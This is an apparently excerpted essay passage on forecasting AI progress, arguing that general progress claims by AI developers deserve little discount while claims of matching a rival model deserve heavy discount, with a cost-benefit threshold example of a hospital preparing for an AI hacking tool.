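
Forecasters have underestimated AI more often than they have overestimated it. Planned Obsolescence, a blog about the future of AI, concluded that progress in language models in 2022 and 2023 had surprised most experts. Forecasts for 2025 were more accurate. Epoch AI found that the median forecast of 40 percent for FrontierMath was almost exactly right, but the one for Cybench, the hacking test, was 20 points too low.

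Forecasters later underestimated AI progress again. In October 2026 Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI, scored 18 months of predictions in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters, who have excellent records on other subjects, did worst, along with the general public. AI experts were closer but still too cautious, and the heads of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic. Todd had been more bullish than most, but even he forecast that models would score only 32 percent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and they had reached 94 percent by September. On Todd's evidence, believing the companies would have produced better forecasts than discounting everything they said.

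This is a serious objection to a rule such as "assume that half of all claims are false". But Todd measured how fast AI as a whole was improving, whereas an equivalence claim compares one system with another. Faster progress makes a developer more likely to reach a fixed mark, such as GPT-4's score, but not more likely to match the leader, because the leader is improving too. A forecaster could have accepted every company's prediction about 2026 and still doubted that GLM-5.2 was as good at coding as Claude Opus 4.7.

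The discount should depend on the kind of claim. When a developer predicts that AI will soon solve a hard benchmark, recent experience favours believing it, or discounting it only slightly. But the arithmetic above applies when a developer claims its own model is as good as another developer's, and an announcement with no evidence should then move the forecast by only a few points.

A low probability can also justify action. Suppose a hospital thinks that being unprepared for a hacking tool as good as Mythos would cost it ten times as much as preparing for one that never arrives. It should prepare if the chance of such a tool arriving is above 1 in 11, or about 9 percent. The 12 percent estimate after Zhou's speech in June was high enough, and so was the 10 percent estimate from the day before.
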